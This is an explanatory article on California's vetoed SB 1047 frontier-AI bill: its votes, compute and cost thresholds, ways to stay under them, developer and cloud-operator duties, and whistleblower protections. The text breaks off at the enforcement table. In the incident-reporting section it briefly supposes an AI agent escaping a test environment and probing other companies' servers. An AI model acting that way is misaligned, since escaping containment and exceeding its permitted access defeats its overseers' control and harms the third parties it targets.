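# California's SB 1047: the fight over regulating only the largest AI models

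## The bill, its path through Sacramento and the question it raised

Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have required companies building the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophe before training and releasing them. State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco wrote the bill, and both houses of the legislature passed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, and a lighter law, SB 53, followed in 2025.

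The final text applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than a set amount of computation. The developer of such a model would have had to write a safety plan, publish a redacted copy and follow it. It would also have had to keep the ability to shut the model down, hire an outside auditor every year, and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general, who could sue. The underlying duty was to take reasonable care that the model did not cause or enable a "critical harm", roughly mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers, promoted a public computing cluster for research, and required operators of large data centers to check on customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model (Kohler, 2024, *All Eyes on Sacramento*, Carnegie Endowment).

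The worry behind the bill came partly from inside the industry. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a June analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, opens with a letter from current and former employees of leading AI companies. They listed risks from deeper inequality and misinformation to a loss of control over autonomous systems, "potentially resulting in human extinction". SB 1047 dealt only with the most extreme of these risks, and other bills took up the rest. The same committee's *2023-24 Legislative Bill Summary* lists 35 measures under artificial intelligence, on subjects such as deepfakes, watermarks, training data and health insurance decisions.

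SB 1047 became a national argument in large part because Meta, Google, Anthropic and other leading AI companies are based in California, as the technology newsletter Platformer noted in *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law*. A duty on how those firms train their models would in practice have affected people who use the models anywhere. Congress had passed no comparable law, and states had been filling such gaps for years. Kohler counts more than a dozen state privacy laws since 2018, a Utah law that makes AI systems disclose what they are, and a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination. Those AI laws dealt with how systems affect individuals, while SB 1047 would have regulated how models are developed, before anyone used them. It stirred more controversy than any of the other state efforts. Members of Congress joined the debate, including Nancy Pelosi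 and Zoe Lofgren, California Democrats who both criticized the bill. Wiener said he would welcome a strong federal law that overrode his own.

### Training, weights and FLOP

An AI model of the kind at issue is a very large collection of numbers called weights. At first the weights are close to random and the model produces nonsense. During training, a program feeds the model text or other data, measures how far its output is from the target, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The program repeats this an enormous number of times. The result is a file of weights, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model.

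Training an AI model consists of arithmetic, so one can measure a training run by counting the operations. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. Models trained with more computation have generally been more capable, so lawmakers used computation as a rough proxy for danger. A developer also knows before training how much computing it has reserved, while nobody can say exactly what the model will be able to do.

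The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) describes the March draft of the bill, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and defined a "computing cluster" as linked machines with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that minimum size, running at full capacity, would reach the threshold in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real training runs take longer because they get only part of the theoretical speed out of their chips. The chips, electricity and buildings push the cost of a single model into the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

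Most people who build with AI do none of this and instead adjust a finished model. The Judiciary Committee defined fine-tuning as changing a model's weights after the initial training by training it further on new data. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on clinical notes, or a startup on tax law, usually for a tiny fraction of the original cost. The bill set a separate threshold for fine-tuning, which brought no developer's duties if it cost less than $10 million.

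Some AI developers keep their models' weights on their own servers and sell access, so they can cut off a customer or withdraw the model. Others publish the weights, which anyone can then download, run and modify. These open-weight models are cheap to build on and hard to monopolize, but their developers have no practical way to recall the copies or restore safeguards that someone has removed.

### From introduction to veto

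In California, the legislator who carries a bill is its author, and an outside organization that promotes it is a sponsor. SB 1047 had three co-sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from AI; Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy; and Encode Justice, a youth-led group that works on AI. The April text, the California Senate's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), lists Senators Richard Roth and Henry Stern as coauthors.

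A bill begins in its author's house, where the Rules Committee sends it to the committees that deal with its subject. For SB 1047, those were Judiciary and Governmental Organization. In each committee, staff write an analysis, members hear witnesses and vote, and the author can amend the text along the way. A bill that would cost the state money then goes to the Appropriations Committee, which puts expensive bills on a "suspense file" and later decides on all of them in one sitting. Bills that pass go to the full house. The other house then repeats the process. If it changes the text, the first house must vote to accept the changes, a step known as concurrence, before the bill goes to the governor.

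SB 1047 went through all these stages. The dates and votes below come from the bill's action history on the tracking site FastDemocracy (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, 2024).

| Date in 2024 | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| February 7 | Wiener introduces the bill | |
| April 2 | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9–0 |
| April 23 | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11–0 |
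| May 16 | Senate Appropriations Committee, after ten days on the suspense file | 5–0 |
| May 21 | Full Senate | 32–1 |
| June 18 | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 8–0 |
| July 2 | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9–1 |
| August 15 | Assembly Appropriations Committee, after eight days on the suspense file | 11–3 |
| August 28 | Full Assembly | 48–16 |
| August 29 | Senate concurs in the Assembly's amendments | 30–9 |
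| September 9 | The legislature presents the bill to the governor | |
| September 29 | Newsom vetoes it | |

The official count in the final Senate vote is 30 to 9, though secondary accounts disagree about it. In CalMatters' *Senate Floor*, the transcript of the August 29 session, the presiding senator, Steven Bradford, announces 29 ayes and 9 noes. The action history lists 30 to 9 and cites page 5639 of the Senate's journal. A vote added after the announcement would explain the difference, although neither record gives a reason. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) for the previous day, which confirms the Assembly's 48–16 vote on SB 1047, includes an example of a late change, in which a member switched from aye to no on an unrelated school bill by unanimous consent.

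Opposition to the bill grew even as amendments narrowed it. One senator voted no in May, when LegiScan's *Votes* (2024) shows seven absent, and nine voted no in August. The legislature printed ten amended versions between March 20 and August 22. Just before the concurrence vote on August 29, Wiener, the bill's author, told the Senate that the Assembly's changes had "significantly narrowed requirements imposed on developers". He was asking for votes, but the changes he named were real, including the removal of some criminal penalties and of a planned new agency. No other senator spoke, and CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) lists the item as taking two minutes.

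Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, one day before the deadline reported in PYMNTS's *AI Safety Bill Clears Hurdle in California, Heads to Governor's Desk* (2024). Overriding a veto in California takes two-thirds of each house, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. The Senate had passed the bill with enough votes to meet that threshold, but the Assembly vote was six short, with 15 members not voting. The legislature did not override the veto, and the bill died.

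### Narrow rule or general brake

Kohler separates the premises that supporters and opponents disputed: whether the most advanced models might cause a catastrophe, whether Washington would act in time to prevent one, and whether it would be better to punish misuse than to regulate development. The answers affect how much slowdown a person will accept, but they don't settle how far a rule like SB 1047 would reach. Lofgren thought the bill focused on "hypothetical rather than demonstrable risks", and someone who agrees with her can still accept that only a few companies would have had to comply. Someone who takes the danger very seriously can still expect the rule to spread.

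Defenders of the bill argued that its reach was narrow because very few organizations can spend $100 million on training one model. That threshold would exclude students, hospitals, two-person companies and nearly all software. Consumer Watchdog's *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor* went further and described the targets as systems "that haven't been invented yet". Defenders also thought the duties were light for the developers the bill did cover. Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, called it "a bare minimum for effective regulation", since each developer would write its own safety protocol and the state would not dictate designs or tests. Wiener argued that the firm that trained a model should take the precautions, so that those who built on it would not have to.

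Dynamist critics, who think progress comes from unplanned, decentralized trial and error, believed the burden would spread beyond the companies building the largest models. So did accelerationists, who want technology to advance as fast as it can. If thousands of businesses build on a few large models, anything that makes those models more expensive, later or less open affects those businesses too, even though the bill never mentions them. Fei-Fei Li, codirector of Stanford's Human-Centered AI Institute, argued more concretely that developers would hesitate to build on a model that its maker might have to switch off, and that academic and public-sector research would suffer most.

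The other half of the critics' argument is that once a state has a definition of a dangerous model and officials to administer it, widening the definition is much easier than writing the first law was, and every incident gives someone a reason to try. They could point to the final text of SB 1047, which would have required the Government Operations Agency to issue regulations updating the definition of a covered model by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, with approval from a new Board of Frontier Models. But the agency could also have used this power to keep the rule narrow. Computing gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold takes in more developers each year unless the agency raises it. No one could have known from the text alone which way the agency would go.

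Each position implies things that one could go and check.

| Where to look | If the rule stays narrow | If it slows technology in general |
|---|---|---|
| Who carries the burden | A handful of developers, each able to spend $100 million on a model | Startups, universities and firms that fine-tune, whether through the legal definitions or through what their suppliers pass on |
| Open-weight models | Large developers go on publishing weights, perhaps after more testing | Large developers stop publishing, or hold back their best models, and cite legal risk |
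| Startups and investment | No visible change in funding or in where founders settle | Money and new firms leave California |
| New models | Releases keep their pace, with more paperwork | Delays or cancellations that trace back to legal duties |
| The rule over time | Amendments and regulations keep the covered class small | Thresholds drop, duties pile up, and other states copy the law in broader form |

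The bill's text and amendments are public, and they provide evidence on the first row and part of the last. The middle rows are harder to assess because SB 1047 never took effect. The closest thing to a trial is SB 53, but it requires less of developers, so an uneventful record under it would be weaker evidence against the fears about SB 1047 than it might seem. Companies also delay models, close their weights and move offices for reasons unrelated to Sacramento, so any such change would need to be linked to the law before it supported the critics.

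## Which models the bill covered

The enrolled text of SB 1047, the version that both houses passed and sent to the governor, covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and that computation cost more than $100 million. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the computation behind AI models, estimates that training Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra took 5×10^25 operations, half the threshold. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) cites a separate Epoch estimate of about $130 million for the total cost of developing the model. Even if all of that money had gone to training computation, the bill would not have covered the model, because its training took too few operations.

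Under the California Senate's enrolled text, the $100 million was the cost of the training computation at average cloud rental prices when training began, as reasonably estimated by the developer. Salaries and data purchases did not count. A company that owned its chips had to price the work as if it had rented them, and a fall in prices during training made no difference. The definition did not mention the developer's size, revenue or location, or the model's purpose. A biology model would have counted on the same terms as a chatbot, although Epoch searched for publicly disclosed models in audio, biology and game-playing and found none above even 10^25 operations.

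Fine-tuning a covered model created a new covered model if it used at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. If it cost that much but used less computation, the result was a "covered model derivative", for which the original developer kept some responsibility. Derivatives also included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software and copies changed by means other than fine-tuning. A copy fine-tuned for $10 million or less, and changed in no other way, was neither a covered model nor a derivative.

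### What 10^26 operations cost

Suppose a developer rents H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, that each perform about 4×10^14 useful operations a second. Training a model with 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours, or a little over three months on 30,000 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, the training run would cost $139 million, and SB 1047 would have covered the model. At $1.44, the same run would cost almost exactly $100 million, and below that price the bill would not have covered the model.

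The result is sensitive to the assumed speed. If engineers got 5×10^14 operations a second out of each chip, they would need only 56 million chip-hours, and the break-even price would rise to $1.80.

At the assumed speed, the number of operations $100 million buys is 1.44×10^26 divided by the hourly price in dollars. To be covered, a model had to exceed that number or 10^26, whichever was larger.

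| Price per H100-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Operations that $100 million buys | Test that sets the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.35 | $163 million | 6.1×10^25 | Computation |
| $2.00 | $139 million | 7.2×10^25 | Computation |
| $1.44 | $100 million | 1.0×10^26 | Both |
| $1.00 | $69 million | 1.4×10^26 | Dollars |
| $0.50 | $35 million | 2.9×10^26 | Dollars |

Newer chips can lower the price of an operation even when they rent for more. A chip that rents for $4 an hour and does four times the work of an H100 brings the effective price of an H100-hour down to $1. Each halving from that price doubles the computation a developer can use before the bill applies. Inflation would also have increased that allowance, because the bill raised its dollar amounts every year from 2026 in line with California's consumer price index. At 3% inflation, the $100 million floor would reach about $116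 million after five years. The dollar test would therefore increasingly have been what exempted smaller developers, even if the computation threshold stayed the same.

Prices can also rise. *The Great GPU Shortage*, from the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, reported a 40% rise in H100 rental prices as demand for AI services jumped in early 2026. Rallies' *H100 GPU Rental Rates Surge 40% to $2.35/Hour* reported an increase of nearly 40% since the previous October, which implies a starting price of about $1.68. On those figures, the cost of the example run rose from about $117 million to $163 million within months. At both prices, coverage still depends on the computation threshold, but a long enough shortage could reverse years of falling hardware prices.

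"Average market price" is also a loose standard. *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, since updated), a list from the consultancy IntuitionLabs, shows hourly rates from $1.49 to $6.98. The example run would cost $103 million at the lowest rate and $485 million at the highest. Amazon's prepaid blocks of H100 time come to $5.97 an hour. The bill named no index and did not specify whether prepaid, spot or long-term contract prices should count. It is possible to construct an average. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes a weighted mean of quotes from many kinds of seller, combined with surveys of contract prices, but the result depends on the weights. A developer whose run came out near $100 million would have had some room to choose a favorable average, as long as the choice was reasonable.

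### Who could move the line

The Government Operations Agency would have had less power to broaden the bill's coverage than critics' fears suggest. It would have updated the definition of a covered model each year from 2027, but could have changed only the computing thresholds of 10^26 operations for initial training and 3×10^25 for fine-tuning. The $100 million and $10 million cost minimums were set in the statute, so only the legislature could have changed them, apart from an automatic adjustment for inflation.

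At $2 per chip-hour, the agency could have covered a few more models by lowering the main threshold from 10^26 operations to about 7.2×10^25. Lowering it further would have had no effect, because models trained with less computation cost under $100 million. The agency could have lowered the fine-tuning threshold by a larger proportion. A run of 3×10^25 operations costs about $42 million in the worked example, so the agency could have cut that threshold to roughly a quarter of its starting value before the $10 million minimum made further cuts ineffective. This would have made some companies that spent heavily on fine-tuning developers with their own duties under the bill, but not a startup spending a few hundred thousand dollars.

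The bill set no numerical limit on raising the thresholds, so the agency could have raised them a long way if the evidence supported it. The bill required it to consider how much computation had gone into models that experts or officials had identified as reasonably likely to cause or enable critical harm, along with similar thresholds in federal rules and comments from industry, academics and the open-source community. If the agency issued no regulation in time, the original thresholds would have stayed in force.

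The nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve each change. The governor would have appointed five members, subject to Senate confirmation: one each from the open-source community and the AI industry, and one specialist each in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The Assembly speaker would have chosen two academics, and the Senate Rules Committee the other two members. No member could have held a financial interest in a company the board regulated. Critics could still expect a later legislature to lower the dollar floors, but it would have had to pass a new bill to do so.

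### Real models against the test

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, no publicly known model met its definition. Pistillo and Villalobos found none above 10^26 operations at the end of that year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies the first model above that threshold as Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. So Consumer Watchdog was right, as far as outsiders could tell, that the bill targeted systems that did not exist yet.

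The estimates below come from two Epoch datasets: a list of very large models through mid-2025 and a table of capability scores for models through June 2026. To make models comparable, the cost estimates apply the worked example's $2 rate to all of them, so they don't represent what each developer paid. GPT-4, for example, predates cheap access to H100s.

| Model | Developer | Estimated operations | Cost at the $2 rate | Over both lines? |
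|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 9.7×10^24 | $13 million | No |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2.1×10^25 | $29 million | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 3.8×10^25 | $53 million | No |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 6.4×10^25 | $89 million | No |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 6.6×10^25 (speculative) | $92 million | No |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 1.5×10^26 (speculative) | $208 million | Probably |
| Grok-3 | xAI | 4.6×10^26 | $639 million | Yes |
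| Grok 4 | xAI | 5.0×10^26 (speculative) | $694 million | Yes |

It is hard for outsiders to tell whether models near the threshold exceed it. Epoch can calculate a model's training computation fairly directly when the developer discloses the size of the model and its training data, or the chips and time used. When the developer discloses little, Epoch often infers the computation from benchmark scores. When it tested that method on models whose computation it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size would be enough to put GPT-4.5 over the threshold of 10^26. For Claude Opus 4, Epoch gave a range of 5×10^25 to 2×10^26, which includes the threshold, and its later table leaves the figure blank. Developers would know their own models' figures, so this uncertainty matters less for compliance than for counting covered models from public information.

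The bill's computation threshold is an imperfect guide to capability. By Epoch's estimates, GPT-5, which OpenAI released as its flagship in August 2025, falls below the threshold, while Grok 4 used more than seven times as much computation and falls well above it. But GPT-5 scored slightly higher on Epoch's index of general capability, 150 against 147.

By the latest count based on published estimates, two models are above 10^26, or three with Claude Opus 4, and all date from 2025. In July 2026 Epoch still named Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Its table gives no computation figure for the leading closed models of 2026 that it lists, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the count covers only models whose computation outsiders can estimate. Epoch finds that the computation behind frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.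 A developer that started from GPT-4.5's level in February 2025 and kept up that pace would have passed 3×10^26 a year later, so several of the undisclosed models are probably over the threshold. That inference calls for caution, because OpenAI's flagship GPT-5 used hardly more computation than GPT-4.5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes reports that companies were no longer getting enough from ever larger initial training runs, though it argues that the race to scale them up is not over.

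In a 2025 report, Epoch projected how many models would exceed each compute threshold. It estimated the largest training run of each future year by extending trends in investment, chip performance and training time, then assumed that other models would be spread out below that run roughly as they had been in the past. The median projection was about 10 models above 10^26 by 2026, around 30 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. The 2030 figure was 61 if investment stalled and 528 if it boomed. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), a forecast to 2028, also starts from Epoch's data, so it is not a fully independent check.

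From those projections, Epoch concluded that regulators would have to raise fixed computation thresholds or cope with a large number of models. But the projections leave out SB 1047's dollar test. If an operation cost a quarter of what it does in the worked example, the bill's threshold would be 2.9×10^26 operations, and fewer than 235 models would exceed it. Several of those models would also share a developer. The European Union's AI Act has no dollar test and presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations. Epoch believes that 33 models on its list to mid-2025 exceed that threshold.

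### Ways to stay under the line

A threshold based on training computation can also miss models. Pistillo and Villalobos examine several ways to get more capability from less of the computation that counts toward the threshold, and consider how SB 1047 would have applied to each.

The simplest way around the threshold is to train in stages. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8×10^25 operations, stops, and later trains it on general data with another 8×10^25, for a total well above 10^26. Pistillo and Villalobos conclude that SB 1047 would apparently not have covered the resulting model, since the bill counted fine-tuning only when the starting model was already covered. That reading is plausible but not certain, because a court could have treated both stages as the training of one model, and the bill required courts to construe it liberally. The EU law is clearer because it counts cumulative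 computation, including fine-tuning.

They wrote their proposed remedy with a 2023 federal executive order in mind. It would add fine-tuning to a model's total computation once the fine-tuning exceeds 15% of the original computation. They derive the 15% figure from a scaling law, a formula that relates computation to a model's prediction error. That error varies by about 1% by chance, so they treat a 2% improvement as a sign of a real gain. Under the formula, a 2% improvement requires 14.4% more computation. Most fine-tuning uses less than 1% of the original computation, so the rule would not affect ordinary users.

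A developer can also use distillation, in which a large "teacher" model generates examples to train a smaller "student." Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this and related methods can cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by up to a factor of ten. A student trained with 2×10^25 operations might then match a model trained with 2×10^26. The estimate is rough because it draws on experiments that used much smaller models and were not designed to measure such savings.

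A company might try to exploit this by training a very large teacher, keeping it in-house and selling only the student. SB 1047's duties began before training, so an unreleased teacher above both thresholds would still have been a covered model. The student's status is less clear. Pistillo and Villalobos think the definition of a covered model derivative could have included it, but that definition referred to copies, and a student has its own weights. If the teacher was not above both thresholds, neither model would have been covered.

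In model expansion, a developer adds new, untrained parameters to a finished model and continues training, which uses 20% to 76% less computation than training from scratch. SB 1047 would not have applied to the expansion of a model that began below the threshold.

Developers can also use the computation after training, by having the model do far more work on each answer, as OpenAI did with o1. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that developers can cut training computation roughly a hundredfold by increasing the computation per answer a hundredfold to a thousandfold. The bill did not count the computation used to produce answers. Cost limits this method, because a developer pays for training once but pays for the extra computation every time someone uses the model.

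For distilled models, Pistillo and Villalobos suggest a threshold ten times lower, 10^25 operations instead of the general 10^26. California's agency could have written that number into a regulation, but it would have had no effect, because a run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million in the worked example, far below the $100 million floor. The floor that exempted small developers would also have exempted a cheaply trained model with frontier abilities until the legislature rewrote the definition.

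## What developers and cloud operators would have had to do

Developers of covered models would have had to guard against "critical harm", and nearly every duty in SB 1047 depended on what that term meant. The California Senate's enrolled text listed four kinds, which counted only if a covered model or a derivative caused or "materially enabled" them:

- Someone creates or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties.
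- A cyberattack on critical infrastructure causes mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and a model either carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it.
- A model acting with limited human oversight causes mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, through conduct that would be a crime if a person did it intentionally, recklessly or with gross negligence.
- Some other grave harm to public safety and security occurs, of comparable severity.

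The bill did not specify how many casualties counted as "mass casualties". Financial damage alone was not enough for a harm involving weapons to qualify, although Inside Global Tech, a blog by lawyers at Covington, applies the $500 million figure to weapons as well. Critical infrastructure meant systems whose failure would seriously damage security, public health or safety in California, so an attack on a power grid serving only Texas would have had to qualify under another part of the definition.

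Most of the harms people associate with AI fell outside this definition. If criminals used a chatbot to write emails that cheated pensioners out of $600 million, the loss would be large enough, but no model would have attacked infrastructure or acted on its own. The attorney general could have tried to use the fourth category, but would have had to argue that the fraud threatened public safety as gravely as a mass-casualty attack. Opponents complained that the bill ignored disinformation, discrimination and job losses (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, compared this to rejecting a wildfire bill because it does nothing about floods, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill* (2024).

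The definition also excluded three kinds of harm. The first was harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from public sources without the model. The second was harm caused by the model combined with other software, if the model contributed nothing material. The third was harm that did not result from the developer creating, storing, using or releasing the model. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which argues for the bill, predicts that judges would ask whether the attacker could have done the same thing anyway.

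*My takes on SB 1047*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the "ordinary person" of tort law seems to know very little, so a developer might be liable for facts about computing that any programmer considers basic. The bill's wording weakens this objection because the test was what information an ordinary person could access, not what that person already knew. But the wording did not settle whether a free paper in a technical journal counts as accessible if an ordinary person might never think to search for it or be able to combine it with ten others. A capable model could find and combine such papers.

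### Before training

SB 1047 would have required a developer to put reasonable security measures in place before training a covered model, to prevent theft, misuse and unsafe modification of the model. A thief who copied the weights would have the complete trained model. The measures would have had to be appropriate to the risks, including attackers with the skill and money to break into a network and stay there, such as foreign intelligence services.

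The company would also have needed to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. That meant stopping the training run and every copy or derivative of the model that the company controlled, but not copies that other people ran on their own machines. If hospitals or utilities depended on the model, the company would have had to consider the disruption a shutdown could cause them.

The largest task before training would have been writing the safety and security protocol. Nobody knows before training what a model will be able to do, so the protocol would mostly have described how the company planned to test the model and respond to the results. It would have had to include a procedure for testing whether the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The company would also have had to explain how its tests accounted for later modifications, since a model that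 refuses to discuss pathogens may stop refusing after someone fine-tunes it, and for the possibility that people would use the model to build another dangerous one. Other parts of the protocol would have set out when the company would shut the model down and how it could change the protocol.

The company would then have had to publish the protocol and send a copy to the attorney general. It could have redacted the protocol only as reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information. The attorney general could have demanded the full version, but journalists could not have obtained it through a public records request. If the company materially changed the protocol, it would have had 30 days to publish the new version.

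A developer would not have needed permission to start training. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, discussing the June version, stressed that the bill created no licensing system and called its requirements "not onerous", partly because developers already claimed to follow similar procedures. Most of them had made voluntary commitments through the White House in 2023 and at an AI summit in Seoul in 2024. Under SB 1047, a company that wrote down a procedure would have had to follow it as written, with named senior staff responsible for compliance.

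Because the bill would have held developers to their own safety protocols, they would have had a reason to promise little. Two provisions discouraged this. First, the protocol had to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to check them. A pledge to withhold the model until a specified test was complete could pass, but a pledge to "take safety seriously" would fail. Second, in judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could compare its protocol with those of developers of similarly powerful models. A protocol much weaker than those of competitors would have strengthened the case against the developer.

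### Before use or release

After training a model, a company could have evaluated it freely. Before releasing the model or using it internally for almost anything else, the company would have had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. For example, a company that kept its model private but used it to write the company's own software would have had to do the assessment first.

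The company would have had to record its tests and results, as far as reasonably possible, in enough detail for someone else to repeat the procedure, and keep those records for as long as the model was available plus five years. It would also have had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and to make sure that people could trace the model's actions, and any resulting critical harm, back to the model.

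The developer would then have faced its only outright prohibition, which barred it from using or releasing the model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The developer would have judged this risk itself, at least at first. The *Section-By-Section Summary* explains an unreasonable risk as one "that a reasonable person would not find reasonable", which would have given the developer little guidance.

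Courts commonly judge whether a company took reasonable care by weighing the likelihood and size of a harm against the cost of preventing it. If a model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of enabling $500 million in damage, the expected loss would be $500,000. A company that skipped a $200,000 test that would have removed the danger would have a hard time calling that reasonable. Skipping a $50 million test might be reasonable, unless lives were also at stake. But nobody can reliably estimate the probability of harm for a new model, so a court would probably have looked at how seriously the company had tried to find out.

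The bill's duties did not apply to the extent that they strictly conflicted with a developer's contract with a federal agency. If the developer sold the same model to the public, the duties applied in full to that use.

### After release

The company's obligations would continue for as long as the model stayed in use.

| Duty | When | Who would see the result |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of compliance, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior | Within 30 days of first use or release, then every year | Attorney general |
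| Review of the protocol and safeguards | Every year | The public, in redacted form, if the protocol changed materially |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | The public and the attorney general, in redacted form; the attorney general could request the full report |
| Safety incident report | Within 72 hours | Attorney general |

In the signed statement, the officer would have had to assess which critical harms the model might reasonably cause or enable, and the risk that following the protocol would not prevent them. The officer would also have had to describe how they verified compliance. An earlier version of the bill required such certifications to be made under penalty of perjury, but the final version did not.

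The auditor would have checked whether the company had met its duties, listed any violations, and assessed whether the senior staff in charge of compliance had real authority. The bill did not require the auditor to decide whether the model was safe. Audits would have begun in January 2026, but the state had until January 2027 to issue binding rules for them. For the first year, auditors would have had little guidance beyond "best practices for auditors", in an industry where few such audits had been done.

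A safety incident was an event that "demonstrably" increased the risk of critical harm in one of four ways: a model acted on its own without a user's request; someone stole, leaked or gained unauthorized access to the weights; a critical safeguard failed; or someone used the model without authorization to cause or enable a critical harm. The 72 hours began once the company knew of the incident, or knew enough to reasonably believe one had occurred.

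The state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2024), called the reporting rules in an early draft vague and warned that they would discourage developers from releasing open models. The final definition of a reportable incident was still open to interpretation. A chatbot that wandered off topic would have acted without a user's request, but it would not demonstrably have made a catastrophe more likely. An AI agent that broke out of a test environment and started probing other companies' servers would have been harder to classify. A careful lawyer would probably have told the company to report it, since reporting would have taken little effort and missing the deadline would have been a violation.

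### Cloud operators

SB 1047 would also have placed duties on companies that ran very large computing clusters. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator would have had to establish the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. It would have had to repeat these checks each time the customer used that much computing power. The operator would also have had to record the internet addresses from which the customer managed the machines, keep records of its own compliance for seven years, give them to the attorney general on request, and be able to shut down whatever the customer was running.

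Banks carry out similar checks to prevent money laundering, and both industries call them "know your customer" rules. The bill's checks were meant to stop someone from renting the computing power to train a dangerous model unnoticed. CalChamber called the obligation "intrusive and unreasonable". The bill gave operators some leeway on privacy, such as letting a corporate customer provide company contact details instead of an individual's.

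Pillsbury (2024), a law firm, warned that the rules could affect startups that rent from these clusters. Few startups would have rented enough computing power for the rules to apply. Even the smallest job that could produce a covered model, a fine-tuning run of 3×10^25 operations, takes about 21 million hours on one H100 chip at the speed assumed in the earlier worked example. A startup using 500 of the chips around the clock would need almost five years. But the bill set no period for adding up a customer's use, so a cautious operator might have started questioning customers earlier than it had to.

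The rules also applied only to clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. An H100 can in theory do about 10^15 per second at the 16-bit precision common in training, so a cluster would have needed about 100,000 of them to qualify. The example run used 30,000. If its operator had no other machines linked to those, a customer could have trained a covered model there without any of these checks. Chips run faster at lower precision, and the bill did not specify which precision counted, so the number of chips needed to qualify was uncertain.

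### Employees who reported problems

Employees are often the first to know that a company has skipped a test, and nondisclosure agreements can make it risky for them to talk. SB 1047 would have made it illegal for developers and their contractors to stop employees from going to the attorney general or the state's Labor Commissioner, or to punish them for doing so. The employee would have needed reasonable cause to believe either that the developer was breaking the rules or that an AI model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

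The second ground was broader than the rest of the bill. It applied even if the employer had broken no law, and even if the model fell below the thresholds. It covered ordinary staff as well as contractors, corporate officers and unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks. An employee who suffered retaliation could ask a court to stop it. The state could publish a complaint, with sensitive details removed, if it thought publication would serve the public.

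Developers would also have had to run an internal channel for anonymous complaints and send the person who complained a monthly update. At least quarterly, they would have had to share the complaints with officers and directors not implicated in them, which would have made it harder for a board to claim later that it had not been told.

### The Board of Frontier Models and CalCompute

Each year from 2027, the Government Operations Agency would have had to issue binding rules for audits and guidance on preventing unreasonable risks. The nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve both before they took effect, and would also have approved changes to the computation thresholds. The audit rules and risk guidance would have had to be at least consistent with federal guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute.

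Developers would have had to consider the state's guidance but would not have been strictly bound by it. But the bill allowed the guidance to spell out "more specific components of, or requirements under," the duties, and a developer that ignored it would have had to justify that choice if taken to court. The agency could therefore have made compliance more demanding for the companies already covered. Critics who expected the burden to grow had a stronger case about the guidance than about the definition of a covered model.

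CalCompute was a proposed public cloud computing service for AI, intended to give researchers and startups access to hardware that only large companies could afford. The bill called for a 14-member group to plan the service but did not create the service itself. The group, drawn from universities, national laboratories, labor organizations, public interest groups and technical experts, would study California's existing computing facilities, estimate what CalCompute would cost to build and run, and recommend who should get to use it. The state would report the plan to the legislature by January 2026.

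The CalCompute section would have had no effect until the legislature funded it in a state budget. The University of California was the preferred host and could have accepted private donations for the project. SB 1047's duties on large developers would have begun whether or not CalCompute, the part that offered something to small developers, ever got funding.

### Enforcement

The attorney general could go to court over any violation, but the available remedies depended on what had happened.

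| Remedy | When it was available | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
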